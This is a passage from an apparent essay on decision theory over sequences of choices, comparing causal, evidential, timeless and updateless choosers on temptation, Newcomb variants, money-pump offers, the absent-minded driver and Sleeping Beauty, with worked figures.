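These figures apply to someone who is unsure what they will do later. A person who could foresee eating on the last ten days, whatever happened before, would have to set d to zero for those days. The backward argument from the daily mugging could then remove their reason to abstain on the earlier days too.

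The link may also weaken as the days get further apart. More generally, abstaining today is better if it prevents, on average, more than half of one later treat. Suppose eating today makes eating tomorrow 20 percentage points more likely, the day after 10 points, then 5, and so on. The total is about 0.4 of a treat, so eating is better, even though tomorrow's 20 points are far above 1.7. If the series began at 30 points, the total would be about 0.6 and abstaining would be better.

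The same form of the test addresses the worry that people seldom think before they eat. Suppose today's reasoning recurs, with the same result, on one later day in 50 and has no bearing on the other days. Over 29 days, it then decides 0.58 of a treat on average, which is just enough to make abstaining the better choice. If it recurs on only one day in 60, the figure falls to 0.48 and eating is better.

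For some people d may be negative. One of Mowshowitz's readers pointed out that people sometimes refuse junk food because they have been eating it all week. If having a treat today makes having one tomorrow less likely, that is another reason to have it today. Another reader feared that skipping a doughnut in the morning would lead to eating twice as much later. The reader with the doughnut sums had checked this and found the opposite, eating 200 to 300 more calories over the rest of the day after a doughnut than without one. A person can only learn the sign of their own d by keeping such a record.

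### Which part of the link counts?

Two people could agree on d and still disagree about the treat because, as with Ainslie's paired rewards, part of the link between today's choice and later ones is causal and part is only evidence. The causal part is habit. The evidence comes from character, meaning a sweet tooth or a weak will that was already there, and from shared reasoning, meaning that today's deliberation will run again and give the same answer.

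A causal decision theorist counts only habit, a timeless decision theorist also counts shared reasoning, and an evidential decision theorist counts all three. The next table shows how much eating on day 1 is worth for different combinations that total 3 points. The person should abstain wherever the figure is negative.

| Where the 3 points come from | Causal | Timeless | Evidential |
|---|---|---|---|
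| 1 habit, 1 character, 1 reasoning | +0.42 | −0.16 | −0.74 |
| All habit | −0.74 | −0.74 | −0.74 |
| All character | +1 | +1 | −0.74 |
| All shared reasoning | +1 | −0.74 | −0.74 |

(Dai's later version of updateless decision theory has no use for d, since a policy that can name the date already fixes what happens on each later day.)

A person could estimate much of the habit part by tossing a coin on some days to decide whether to have the treat. The result of the toss doesn't depend on character or reasoning, so any extra eating after the days when the coin assigned a treat must be an effect of the treats themselves. This would miss another effect, the discouragement that follows a lapse the person chose. No similar experiment separates character from shared reasoning. Both lead to the same pattern, in which people who choose to eat today tend to choose to eat tomorrow, and a timeless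 decision theorist needs a principled way to tell them apart.

### When two computations are the same

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) presented the successor to timeless decision theory to academic philosophers. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares) calls its central idea "subjunctive dependence". A person using the theory assumes that all things implementing the same mathematical function give the same result, and that their results would still match if the function had a different output. This logical dependence is supposed to hold between one day's decision and the next.

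MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, argues that this dependence is much rarer than the theory's supporters need. A predictor in Newcomb's problem might know only that Scottish people tend to take one box and English people tend to take both. This predictor does not run anything like the chooser's reasoning, so a functional decision theorist would seem bound to dismiss the correlation and take both boxes. Yet supporters had given the appeal of taking one box as a main reason to adopt the theory. People's forecasts about their own diets are often similar to this predictor's. A woman who expects to eat sweets next week because her whole family does has a good forecast, but it isn't based on a shared computation.

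Some of the people who replied were happy to take both boxes there, pointing out that no choice can make an English person Scottish, so the prediction will be the same either way. Abram Demski suggested that the dependence might be partial. Suppose a tenth of Scots had read a certain fairy tale as children, and the tale was connected with how they choose. If one reader's reasoning had come out differently, the choices of that tenth could have been different too. In the same way, someone's reasoning today might determine their choices on a few later days, while appetite determines the rest.

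MacAskill's deeper objection is that there may be no fact about whether two things run the same algorithm. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that give the same answers, except that the foreign one shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. If the foreign minus sign means "negative", the second calculator works out the sum and reverses its sign. If people there use it to mean "positive", the two calculators do the same thing in different notation. The devices are physically the same under both readings, and which algorithm each one runs depends on how people interpret the display.

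A person may frame the question of whether to eat a treat differently on different days. On Monday a man asks himself "Shall I have the treat?" and answers yes. On Tuesday he asks "Shall I keep to my diet?" and answers no. He eats the treat both times, but it isn't obvious whether he ran one computation twice or two computations with opposite outputs.

One commenter found the calculators "clearly isomorphic", meaning that each state of one corresponds to a state of the other, and thought that was all the theory needed. People should use whichever interpretation is relevant to the problem. If a French-speaking copy of you announces its choice in French, you match its words to yours by the box they refer to. By that test, Monday's yes and Tuesday's no are the same answer, since both lead to the man eating the treat.

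This deals with notation, but the man may also reach his answer differently on different days. He might refuse on Wednesday after adding up calories and on Thursday because the treat looks stale. In an online exchange about a similar case, someone asked about a prisoner's dilemma partner who uses a completely different algorithm but makes the same choice as you 90 percent of the time. A defender of the theory replied that the details of the partner's algorithm don't matter if you are confident that their behaviour would match yours, and that this is why "functional" was a better name than "algorithmic". The questioner objected that two unrelated algorithms whose outputs happen to agree don't seem to have the dependence that the theory's papers define. If the defender is right, much of what looked like evidence of character may count as shared reasoning, and timeless choosers will act more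 like evidential ones.

Demski, who had commented on a draft of the critique, conceded that the problem is a big challenge for the theory. But he thinks he would need facts about which computations are running even without the theory, for instance to say whether an organism is suffering, if suffering depends on computation. He suggested that people could treat the dependence as a matter of judgement, as they treat the probabilities in a decision problem. He also argued that causal decision theorists face the same difficulty, because physics is mathematics, but he apparently withdrew that argument after a reader replied that "what if this had been different?" already has a clear meaning for a physical system.

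MacAskill also objects to sudden jumps. One could change a physical process step by step from a mere cause of a correlation into something that predicts the chooser, and at some tiny step the advice would switch from taking two boxes to taking one. Commenters answered that every decision rule has such thresholds. If hotel A's price gradually rises above hotel B's, a traveller switches at some penny. The two hotels are about equally good at that point, as eating and abstaining are when d is 1/58, but moving 3 points from "character" to "shared reasoning" changes the value of eating from +1 to −0.74 in one step. Demski's partial dependence would soften this jump, since the points could move gradually.

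In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz objects to another step, the way the theory evaluates options. To evaluate eating, a functional decision theorist imagines that a mathematical function outputs "eat". If the function really outputs "abstain", this is like imagining that a sum has a different answer. Anything follows from a false mathematical statement, so without special rules the person could conclude that eating leads to any result. Schwarz notes that Yudkowsky and Soares call this an open question and give no such rules.

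One of his examples applies to repeated choices. Suppose the function gives one output for one problem and another output for a different problem. When we imagine changing the first output, should the second stay the same? For the treat-eater, day 1 and day 30 may be different problems, because 29 treats remain after day 1 and none remain after day 30. If both outputs change together, the person might refuse a treat on day 1 because of the advantages of refusing on day 30. If each output stays fixed while the other changes, the two days are separate choices and the person eats the treat.

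Schwarz asks why the theory doesn't use a simpler supposition, such as "I am the kind of agent who chooses A". Some possible people do choose A, so this involves no false mathematics. But it would have a large effect in the treats case, because imagining that you are the kind of person who eats them means imagining a different character as well as different reasoning. The two parts of d that a timeless decision theorist wants to separate would then count together.

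Schwarz also thinks the theory links a person to too many other choosers. In his case *Procreation*, a man is sure that having children would make him miserable, but has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and used functional decision theory. If the theory advised against children, the man would probably never have been born. He values existing, even in misery, so the theory tells him to have children. One commenter argued that the case is impossible, since each father's choice would need the same explanation, back to a first ancestor who had no such reason. Schwarz answered that he meant that the father only *probably* chose the same way.

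The last treat raises the same issue. If a person on day 30 imagines that their reasoning leads them to eat on both of the last two days, eating looks 9 units worse than abstaining. But they remember abstaining yesterday, so no harm is coming. A timeless decision theorist who takes that memory into account therefore eats.

For many everyday temptations, a person can choose without settling what makes two computations the same. Followers of all three theories abstain if habit alone makes d larger than 1.7 points on day 1, and they all eat if all the parts of d together come to less than that. The question matters between these two cases, when a person's later choices resemble today's for reasons that today's treat does little to cause.

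## Which way of choosing does better over a sequence?

Even if decisions on different days count as one choice, people who choose for a whole series might not do better than people who make each choice separately. Decision theorists test this by inventing short sequences of choices and working out what each kind of chooser would earn.

### The next act or the whole policy

Philosophers devised causal and evidential decision theory mainly for single choices. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) extends both to a person who alternates between acting and observing the result for a fixed number of steps. Each observation e brings utility u(e), and the person wants the highest total. The world also has a hidden state s, such as an illness or the contents of a closed box, which may influence both what the person does and what they observe.

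The person works out the value of a policy one step at a time:

value now = Σ P(e) × [u(e) + value from the next step on]

The rules differ only in the probability they use for the next observation. Let h be everything that has happened so far, a the next act and π the policy.

| Rule | Probability of the next observation | Belief about the hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Action-evidential | P(e given h and a) | P(s given h and a) |
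| Policy-evidential | P(e given h, a and the rest of π) | P(s given h and π from now on) |
| Causal | P(e given h and do(a)) | P(s given h) |

An action-evidential chooser treats only "what I do next" as evidence, while a policy-evidential chooser also uses "the kind of agent I am". Causal theory has only one version, because Everitt and colleagues prove that the prediction is the same whether the person sets only the next act or all their later acts as well. Acts set in this way give no evidence about the hidden state and can't affect an observation that comes before them. Everitt and colleagues also require that a policy still look best at every later step, so nobody can plan an act that they would refuse to carry out.

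The two evidential rules lead to different choices in a story about a parasite that makes people fond of cats. Half of all people have the parasite. An infected person loses 10 units, or only 4 if a doctor removes it. Someone who skips the doctor then has a 20 percent chance of meeting a kitten if infected, and is certain to meet one if healthy. Petting the kitten gains 1 unit. Infected people pet kittens 80 percent of the time, and healthy people 20 percent.

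Neither evidential chooser would pet a kitten, since doing so would be evidence of infection. For the action-evidential chooser, skipping the doctor is worth about −4.3 and going is worth −4, so they go. The policy-evidential chooser reasons before any kitten appears that they wouldn't pet one, and so are probably healthy. This raises the value of skipping the doctor to about −3.5, so they stay at home. (The exact figure depends on how the model treats the case where no kitten comes. If "I would not pet one" is a fact about the person's character, the chance of infection falls to 20 percent and staying at home is worth −2, so they still stay at home.) A causal chooser would pet the kitten, but goes to the doctor because skipping is worth −4.4 to them.

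If half of the policy-evidential choosers are infected, the same proportion as among other people, they average −5 by staying at home. They would be making a mistake much like that of a man who plans to exercise every day and cancels his check-up because people who exercise every day have healthy hearts.

Everitt and colleagues also describe two versions of Newcomb's problem with an added first step and a 99 percent reliable predictor. In one, the person can pay $300,000 to sign a contract that fines them $2,000 for taking both boxes. Both evidential choosers refuse, take one box and expect $990,000. The causal chooser knows that without the contract they would take both boxes, which is worth $501,000 in the model because the million has a 50 percent chance of being there. They sign and end up with $700,000, if they can sign before the prediction.

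In the other version, the person may look into the opaque box before choosing. A causal chooser takes both boxes either way, so doesn't mind looking. Both evidential choosers refuse to look, because they would take both boxes once they knew what was inside. The action-evidential chooser values looking and then taking both at $501,000, so would pay up to $489,000 to keep the box shut. The policy-evidential chooser values it at only $11,000, so would pay up to $979,000.

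### Paying to avoid tomorrow's offer

The causal chooser who pays for the contract still gets something for the money. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who can make such a person give money away. In the paper's *Adversarial Offer*, the seller sells two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box she predicted he would not buy. Her predictions are right 75 percent of the time.

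The box he buys contains the $3 only a quarter of the time, so he loses 25 cents on average by buying. But a causal decision theorist treats the contents as fixed. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that she predicted he would buy nothing, the first box or the second. The first box is full with probability p₀ + p₂ and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to at least 1, so at least one of the two probabilities is 1/2 or more. He values that box at $1.50 or more, so he buys it.

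The seller doesn't have to be very good at predicting. With 51 percent accuracy, she could put $2.03 in the boxes instead of $3 and still make about half a cent per sale. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that people are usually this predictable. By October 2020, an online rock-paper-scissors program had reportedly won 61 percent more often than it lost, over about 2.2 million rounds.

The longer version starts a day earlier. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. The buyer can't commit himself in advance to refusing the boxes, and he foresees that he will buy one on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average. So he pays the 20 cents, although he could have kept all his money by refusing both offers. Over 30 such weeks he would lose $6 for certain.

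Causal decision theorists can often explain why their advice changes from one day to the next. In Newcomb's problem, for example, they would pay to bind themselves before the prediction is made, but not afterwards. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that no such event happens between Monday and Tuesday, since the seller made her prediction before both days.

If anything is wrong, though, the basic mistake is wanting a box on Tuesday, not paying on Monday. Wanting the box is a problem even when there is only one choice. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that someone who used evidential theory on Monday but expected to use causal theory on Tuesday would also pay. A defender of time-slice rationality could compare this with paying 20 cents to stop a friend from making a bad purchase with your money.

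Choosing a whole policy on Monday doesn't fix this either. A causal chooser who compared policies would not pay the 20 cents, because refusing both offers is better. But by the same reasoning as before, buying one of the boxes would look better still, so the chooser would buy one and lose 25 cents on average instead of a certain 20 cents.

The advice of such a "policy" version of causal theory can also depend on when the first decision is made. Suppose someone decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans their brain on Friday, and they face Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If they should follow the policy they would have committed to before their first decision, they should take one box. Without the peppermint decision, their first decision would come after the scan, and they should take both boxes.

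Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, defends a different version of causal theory, in which an act must still look best to the person who has decided on it. A buyer who settles on the first box then expects it to be empty and prefers the second, and if he settles on the second, he prefers the first. He can't settle on buying nothing either, so he stays undecided. If the seller can't foresee how his indecision will end, the buyer will often get a full box and make a profit. He then has no reason to pay on Monday, and will do better than an evidential decision theorist, who buys nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply to a similar defence, in which the buyer tosses a coin, that the seller could leave both boxes empty whenever she predicted that he would leave the choice to chance.

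Schwarz finds a case by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow more puzzling. A person picks one of three boxes arranged in a circle and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one. A predictor has left nothing in the box she expects the person to end up with, $100 in the box after it and a bill for $100 in the box before it. If she predicted no swap, the person's box contains nothing and the next contains $100. If she predicted a swap, the person's box contains the bill and the next contains nothing. Either way, the next box is worth $100 more and swapping costs $60, so a causal chooser swaps. If the predictor is never wrong, the causal chooser always loses $60, while someone who would never swap breaks even.

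Gallow explains the loss by treating a person's successive selves as separate agents who can bring about a bad result together, like herders who overgraze a common pasture. Schwarz accepts the general idea but doesn't think it applies here. Herders overgraze because each wants more for himself, whereas both of these selves want the same total. He thinks the case is closer to Newcomb's problem, because the predictor puts a bill in the first box only for people who will swap.

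### Betting on the prediction

Arif Ahmed's Newcomb Insurance case, from his book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, tests the principle behind taking both boxes, not how much money doing so earns. As Schwarz describes it in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, the transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 only if the predictor expected the person to take that box alone. After choosing, but before seeing what is inside, the person must bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

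The last column below is the average result for someone who follows the plan when the predictor is 99 percent reliable.

| Plan | Prediction: one box | Prediction: both | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 | $123 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 | −$23 |

Anyone who trusts the predictor will bet "right" when the time comes. Under causal theory, someone who foresees this may choose one box or both, depending on what they think the predictor expected. But whichever they choose, another plan would have paid $50 more under either prediction. The fourth plan beats the first in this way, and the second beats the third.

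Causal decision theorists take both boxes in Newcomb's problem on the principle that people should not choose an act that is certain to leave them worse off than some alternative. Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle also supports applying it to sequences of choices, where causal decision theory violates it. Schwarz replies that the principle tells people to do as well as they can in their present situation. When they choose a box, they don't control the later bet, and when they bet, they can't change the box. Like Hedden, he compares the two choices to those of two prisoners, and he concludes that plans a person can't bring about are irrelevant to what they should do now.

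The averages support part of this reply, because someone who followed the plan that beats "one box, bet right" under either prediction would lose $23 on average. Ahmed's example may weaken the argument for taking both boxes, but it doesn't show that causal choosers lose money by deciding separately.

Someone who decides one step at a time can earn more than someone who chooses a whole plan. In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz lets the person toss a coin to choose between one box and both, and assumes that the predictor can foresee the decision to toss but not the result. He also assumes that when several choices would each still look best once made, the person picks the most profitable. Someone who decides one step at a time then takes one box, bets "right" and gets $125. Someone who must choose a whole plan can't settle on that plan, because as soon as they do, "both boxes,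 bet wrong" looks better. The only plan they can settle on is to toss the coin and bet "wrong", which averages $75 if the predictor is equally likely to guess either way. The person who decides one step at a time should therefore turn down an offer to bind their later choice.

*Newcomb Insurance* works because a causal chooser assigns one probability to the box being full while deciding and another afterwards. The note *Dutch-Booking CDT* turns this gap into a certain loss by having the person bet once as part of the decision and again immediately afterwards. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the opaque box is full and plans to take both boxes. They would pay $49 for a ticket that comes with that choice and pays $100 if the box is full. Once they have chosen, they think the chance is 1 percent and sell the ticket for $2, losing $47.

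### Ten baseball games

Frank Arntzenius designed a sequence in which evidential decision theorists do worse. Meacham works it out for ten games between the Yankees and the Red Sox, where the Yankees have a 90 percent chance of winning each game.

| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 |

Before each bet, a predictor who is never wrong tells the person whether they will win or lose it. A causal decision theorist ignores the prediction, since it has no effect on the game, and bets on the Yankees. Their average gain is 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70 a game, or $7 in all. An evidential decision theorist bets on the Red Sox whatever the prediction, because they prefer winning $2 to winning $1 if told they will win, and losing $1 to losing $2 if told they will lose. Their average loss is $7 in all.

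Ahmed and Price (2012), in *Arntzenius on ‘Why ain’cha rich?’*, object that the example is subtly incoherent and that this weakens it as an argument against evidential theory. The example does need careful handling, because someone who bets on the Red Sox after hearing "you will win", and on the Yankees after hearing "you will lose", would make either announcement false whenever the Yankees win. Meacham therefore excludes such people from betting.

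In his book, Ahmed also argues that the 90 percent record no longer matters once the bettor has heard the prediction. He compares her to someone who has felt faint all weekend and is deciding whether to have a medical check-up. Population statistics are of little use to such a person, because she already has reason to think she is ill.

That argument justifies each bet better than it justifies the series. Among bets that the predictor has said will win, those on the Red Sox do pay more. But people who bet on the Yankees hear "you will win" nine times out of ten, while people who bet on the Red Sox hear it once in ten. The prediction depends on how a person bets, whereas feeling faint doesn't depend on whether a person later sees a doctor.

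The loss of $7 also depends on the bettor learning nothing about her later bets from the present one. After either announcement, backing the Yankees leaves her $1 worse off than backing the Red Sox, but in each later game it is worth $1.40 more on average. If k games remain after this one, and backing the Yankees now raises the probability that she backs them in each of those games by d, she should do so when 1.4 × k × d is more than 1. This requires d to exceed about 8 percentage points in the first game and about 71 in the ninth. In the tenth, no later games remain, so she backs the Red Sox. If she is certain of that last bet from the start, her reason for backing the Yankees can fail in each earlier game in turn, as in the daily mugging.

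### What timeless and updateless choosers would earn

Everitt and colleagues noted that nobody had yet explicitly formalised timeless or updateless theory, so most verdicts for these theories have to be worked out from their rules. The table gives average results when the predictor knows how the person chooses, in dollars except in the parasite case. An asterisk marks a verdict inferred here from the theory's rule. "Timeless" means a chooser who updates on what they see and treats each round separately.

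| Sequence | Causal | Evidential | Timeless | Updateless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb with a contract | 700,000 | 990,000 | 990,000* | 990,000* |
| Newcomb with a chance to look | 11,000 | 990,000 | 990,000* | 990,000* |
| Parasite and doctor | −4 | −4 or −5 | −4* | −4* |
| Adversarial Offer | −0.25 | 0 | 0* | 0* |
| The same, with Monday's offer | −0.20 | 0 | 0* | 0* |
| Swapping boxes for $60 | −60 | 0 | 0* | 0* |
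| Newcomb Insurance, predictor never wrong | 125 or 25 | 125 | 125* | 125* |
| Ten baseball bets | +7 | −7 | −7* | +7* |

Oesterheld and Conitzer read functional decision theory, the successor to timeless decision theory, as refusing both boxes in the single Adversarial Offer. In the parasite case, timeless and updateless choosers go to the doctor because the infection doesn't depend on the output of their reasoning.

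In two rows, the result depends on whether the chooser updates. A timeless chooser would take both boxes after looking inside, so they avoid looking. An updateless chooser would take one box whether or not they looked, so they wouldn't pay to keep it shut. In the baseball bets, an updateless chooser compares policies before hearing any announcement and always bets on the Yankees. A timeless chooser who treats each announcement as settled bets on the Red Sox, unless a single computation determines enough of the later bets. Functional decision theory may do better than this column suggests, since Schwarz reports that its followers take only one box even when both are transparent.

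No other chooser beats the updateless one in any row. This is expected, because updateless theory selects the policy with the highest average by the beliefs held at the start, and the table ranks people by that same average. Someone who thinks choices should be judged by what a person knows when making them has no reason to accept the ranking.

### Are winnings the right measure?

In the usual argument from winnings, critics ask causal decision theorists why they aren't rich if they're so rational. The standard reply is that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. Meacham finds this consistent but weak, since an evidential decision theorist will deny that an act which reliably brings a reward is irrational. A better reply would be to find cases where evidential decision theorists end up poorer, such as the baseball bets. Weatherson (2024), in *Why ain’t evidentialists rich?*, describes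 another case involving a sequence of choices, and notes that for almost any two theories there are cases where each does better than the other.

Counting wins across invented cases is pointless because, as Oesterheld and Conitzer observe, any theory does worse than a rival when somebody pays people simply for following the rival. Their narrower test is whether a person gives money away when she could walk away and lose nothing. The buyer of the boxes does this, but the baseball bettor doesn't, at least as Meacham describes the case, because she can't sit out a game after hearing that she will lose.

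Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents a debate about which long-run comparisons are fair. Erica, who takes one box, says that riches are evidence of rationality when a person repeatedly faces the same choice and makes it the same way. Chloe, who takes both, objects that this compares people who had different opportunities, since the opaque box kept containing a million dollars for Erica but was always empty for her. The same difficulty arises in the daily version of counterfactual mugging, where people who pay end the month richer because Omega makes them better offers.

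Another way to excuse a poor result is to blame the person's inability to make binding commitments, as Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne did for Satan's apple. Meacham calls the idea behind their defence the Binding Principle.

The principle favours evidential theory in the argument about riches. An evidential decision theorist who could bind herself would commit to the Yankees before hearing any predictions and win $7. She would also commit to one box before looking inside. But if the predictor made its prediction before a causal decision theorist was born, no commitment of hers could affect it, so she would still take both boxes and get $1,000. The principle would therefore excuse evidential theory's losses but not this one of causal theory's, because binding can't prevent it.

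The principle would also excuse causal theory in a case that Meacham adapts. Death has predicted which city a man will be in tomorrow and written it in his appointment book. The man stands halfway between Damascus and Aleppo, an hour's walk from each, and jackals will eat him if he isn't in a city within five hours. Each step towards Aleppo makes him more confident that Death is waiting there, so he turns round, and the same thing happens on the way to Damascus. He walks back and forth for four hours, tired and thirsty, before heading for the nearer city. If he could bind himself, he would pick a city and go straight there.

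Meacham rejects the principle because a problem in which people can bind themselves is a different problem. Saying that the man would be fine if he could commit himself amounts to saying that he would be fine in some other situation. A weaker principle is more plausible, namely that a theory isn't at fault if no rule could avoid the bad result without binding. But this doesn't excuse causal or evidential theory, since some rules do avoid it. One of them ranks strategies for a person's whole life by

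Σ (initial probability of w, given the strategy) × (initial utility of w)

where w ranges over the ways the world might be. The person then does whatever the best strategy prescribes for the present situation. Meacham calls this *committal* decision theory. It is close to Dai's proposal of the same year, and it doesn't require anyone to have made a plan or a promise.

Meacham also considers whether a rule is *self-recommending*, meaning that the behaviour it produces is among the strategies that the rule itself ranks best. This test doesn't require comparing different people's winnings. Neither standard theory always passes it, even for people with fixed values who update normally and expect to follow the rule. Evidential theory ranks the strategy of taking one box after seeing the million above the behaviour it produces, and causal theory does the same with the strategy of stopping after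 a hundred slices of Satan's apple. This is a more serious objection than that a theory's followers end up poorer than other people, because it judges the theory by its own standard. A time-slice theorist could still answer that a rule for choosing acts doesn't also have to be the best rule to be known for following.

Judging strategies in advance has a drawback, which matters more in cases of everyday temptation than in cases with predictors. Meacham's example is an alcoholic who enjoys the local bar but expects to drink if she goes. Suppose an evening there is worth 5 units if she doesn't drink and −20 if she does, and staying at home is worth 0. If she has a 70 percent chance of giving in, going is worth 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 20 = −12.5, so she should stay at home. But committal theory evaluates each strategy as though she will follow it, so it assigns 5 to "go and don't drink" and recommends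 going to the bar.

Also, in the money cases, a dollar won on Monday is worth the same to the person on Tuesday, so they can add up their winnings and agree on the total at every step. The person offered 30 treats has no such agreed total, because their weights change every morning.

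## Days the chooser cannot tell apart

A person offered the same treat on two mornings can always tell the mornings apart, if only by the date. Game theorists and philosophers have invented cases that remove even this difference, because the chooser forgets what they have already done. If two occasions look the same to the chooser, no policy can assign them different acts.

### The absent-minded driver

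Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, imagine a man in a bar planning his drive home. He lives off the second exit of the highway, and getting home is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area and is worth 0. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed another. He isn't allowed to leave himself a note.

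If he can't randomise, he has two plans. Leaving at any exit he sees pays 0, because he leaves at the first, and always driving on pays 1. If he can randomise, he can drive on with some probability p at each exit. He then gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so the plan is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

Tossing a fair coin at each exit is worth 1.25. The best value of p is 2/3, which is worth 4/3.

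When the driver reaches an exit, he seems to have no reason to change his plan, because he always knew he would reach one and he wants the same things as before. But if his plan was to drive past both exits, he is equally likely to be at either one, so leaving seems to be worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, twice the value of the plan. If he would leave for that reason, however, he would have left at the first exit. So this must be the first exit, where leaving is worth 0, and he should drive on.

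Randomising doesn't remove the difficulty. A driver who continues past each exit with probability p = 2/3 reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips in three. When he is at an exit, the chance that it is the first is therefore 1 ÷ (1 + 2/3) = 3/5.

*The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) shows that it can be right to change one's probabilities without learning anything unexpected. A passenger sits in a car that leaves the highway with probability 1/2 at each of two identical exits. A $30 ticket pays $100 if the car passes both. At the start the chance of that is 1/4, so the ticket loses $5 on average. At an exit the passenger should put the chance at 1/3, which makes the ticket worth buying. Someone who buys one ticket at every exit gains $5 per trip on average, because they buy more tickets on the trips where the car gets further.

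### Three ways to reason at the exit

Suppose the driver has planned on p = 2/3 and, at an exit, considers raising it by one percentage point. At the first exit, leaving is worth 0 and driving on is worth 2 on average, because he then gets home a third of the time and otherwise reaches the motel, so the increase gains 0.02. At the second exit, driving on is worth 3 less than leaving, so the increase loses 0.03.

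| Method | Effect of one more point | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Fix both exits together, without updating | 0.02 − ⅔ × 0.03 = 0 | Keep p = 2/3 |
| Update, then fix both exits together | ⅗ × (0.02 − 0.02) − ⅖ × 0.03 = −0.012 | Lower p, to 1/3 |
| Update, then choose only the present act | ⅗ × 0.02 − ⅖ × 0.03 = 0 | Keep p = 2/3 |

A driver who updates and then fixes both exits is maximising

⅗ × (4p − 3p²) + ⅖ × (4 − 3p)

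which is highest at p = 1/3. He expects 1.8 from this change, against 1.6 from the old plan. But people who drive on a third of the time average only 1 per trip, less than the 4/3 they could have had. He has counted the second exit twice. His forecast from the first exit already includes what he will do at the second, and he counts that choice again for the possibility that he is at the second exit now.

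Adjusting the beliefs doesn't repair this. Someone who drives on a third of the time should no longer think that the chance of being at the first exit is 3/5. If he keeps revising until his beliefs and his plan agree, Piccione and Rubinstein calculate, he leaves with probability 5/9, which averages about 1.19. A commenter under Dai's LessWrong post *the absent minded driver* lets the belief vary with p from the start, which gives

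(8p − 6p²) ÷ (1 + p)

The formula is highest at about p = 0.53, where the real average payoff is about 1.28. Its numerator is exactly twice the value of the plan, and its denominator is the average number of exits the driver passes. The formula therefore gives an average over exits, in which a trip past both exits counts twice. The driver can raise that average by passing fewer exits, but he receives only one payoff per trip.

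*The Absent-Minded Driver* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) denies that there is a paradox. It argues that a driver at one exit controls only what he does there. He should update his beliefs about which exit he is at, take his behaviour at the other exit as given, and ask whether to change what he does at this one. If he drives on two-thirds of the time at the other exit, leaving and driving on are both worth 1.6, so he has no reason to depart from the plan.

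He also has no reason to stick to it, since he would be equally content to leave for certain. But if this thought led him to leave whenever he saw an exit, he would always end up in the disastrous area. In their reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein ask what "mysterious psychic process" could make him believe that a change now is no evidence about what he will do later in identical circumstances. They do not claim to resolve the paradox, and think a driver could sensibly reason in several ways.

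If the driver can't randomise and chooses only his present act, he won't want to stick to either plan. If he always drives on, he would rather leave this once. If he always leaves, he knows he is at the first exit and would rather drive on this once. Dai counts this against the approach, and asks why the driver shouldn't simply remember the best plan, or work it out again at each exit, and carry it out. An updateless chooser does this, driving on with probability 2/3 if he can randomise and always driving on if he can't.

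It is less certain what timeless decision theory recommends here. The same computation runs at both exits, so the driver chooses as though his choice determines what he does at both. But if he also updates on being at an exit, in the way that gives 3/5, he counts the second exit twice. One of Dai's readers asked whether the theory gets this case right, and noted that nobody had specified the theory formally enough to check.

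### Settling for the worse match

Choosing only the present act can preserve the best plan, as in the driver's case, but it can also preserve a bad one. In an invented example, experimenters wake someone on Monday and on Tuesday, erasing the person's memory of Monday in between. Each day the person presses button A or button B. Pressing A both times pays 10, pressing B both times pays 1, and pressing different buttons pays nothing.

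Someone who takes the other day's choice as given, and thinks it will be A with probability q, values A at 10q and B at 1 − q, so they press B whenever q is below 1/11. A person who starts out expecting B therefore presses B on both days and gets 1. Neither press looks like a mistake, because switching to A on only one day would get them 0. Someone who chooses one policy for both days compares 10 for A with 1 for B and presses A. A timeless chooser also presses A, because they treat the choices on both days as a single output.

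Itzhak Gilboa modelled the driver as two independent agents, either of whom might reach the first exit. Piccione and Rubinstein also mention that if one agent always leaves and the other always drives on, their average payoff is 2, which is more than the driver could average with any plan. The driver can't arrange this, because he would need to know at each exit which agent he was.

Suppose a sign in the room gives the day, but the person still forgets on Tuesday what they pressed on Monday. Piccione and Rubinstein use such a case to show that a chooser who treats each decision separately can stay with the worse pair of acts. With the sign there, a timeless chooser must decide whether "what shall I press on Monday?" and "what shall I press on Tuesday?" are the same computation. A policy chooser can skip this question, because A on both days is the best of the four possible policies.

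### Bets in Sleeping Beauty

Philosophers have argued about the same kind of double counting in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, when she has no memory of Monday. *Halfers* think that on waking she should give heads a probability of 1/2, since she knew she would wake either way. *Thirders* think she should give it 1/3, since over many repetitions a third of her wakings would follow heads.

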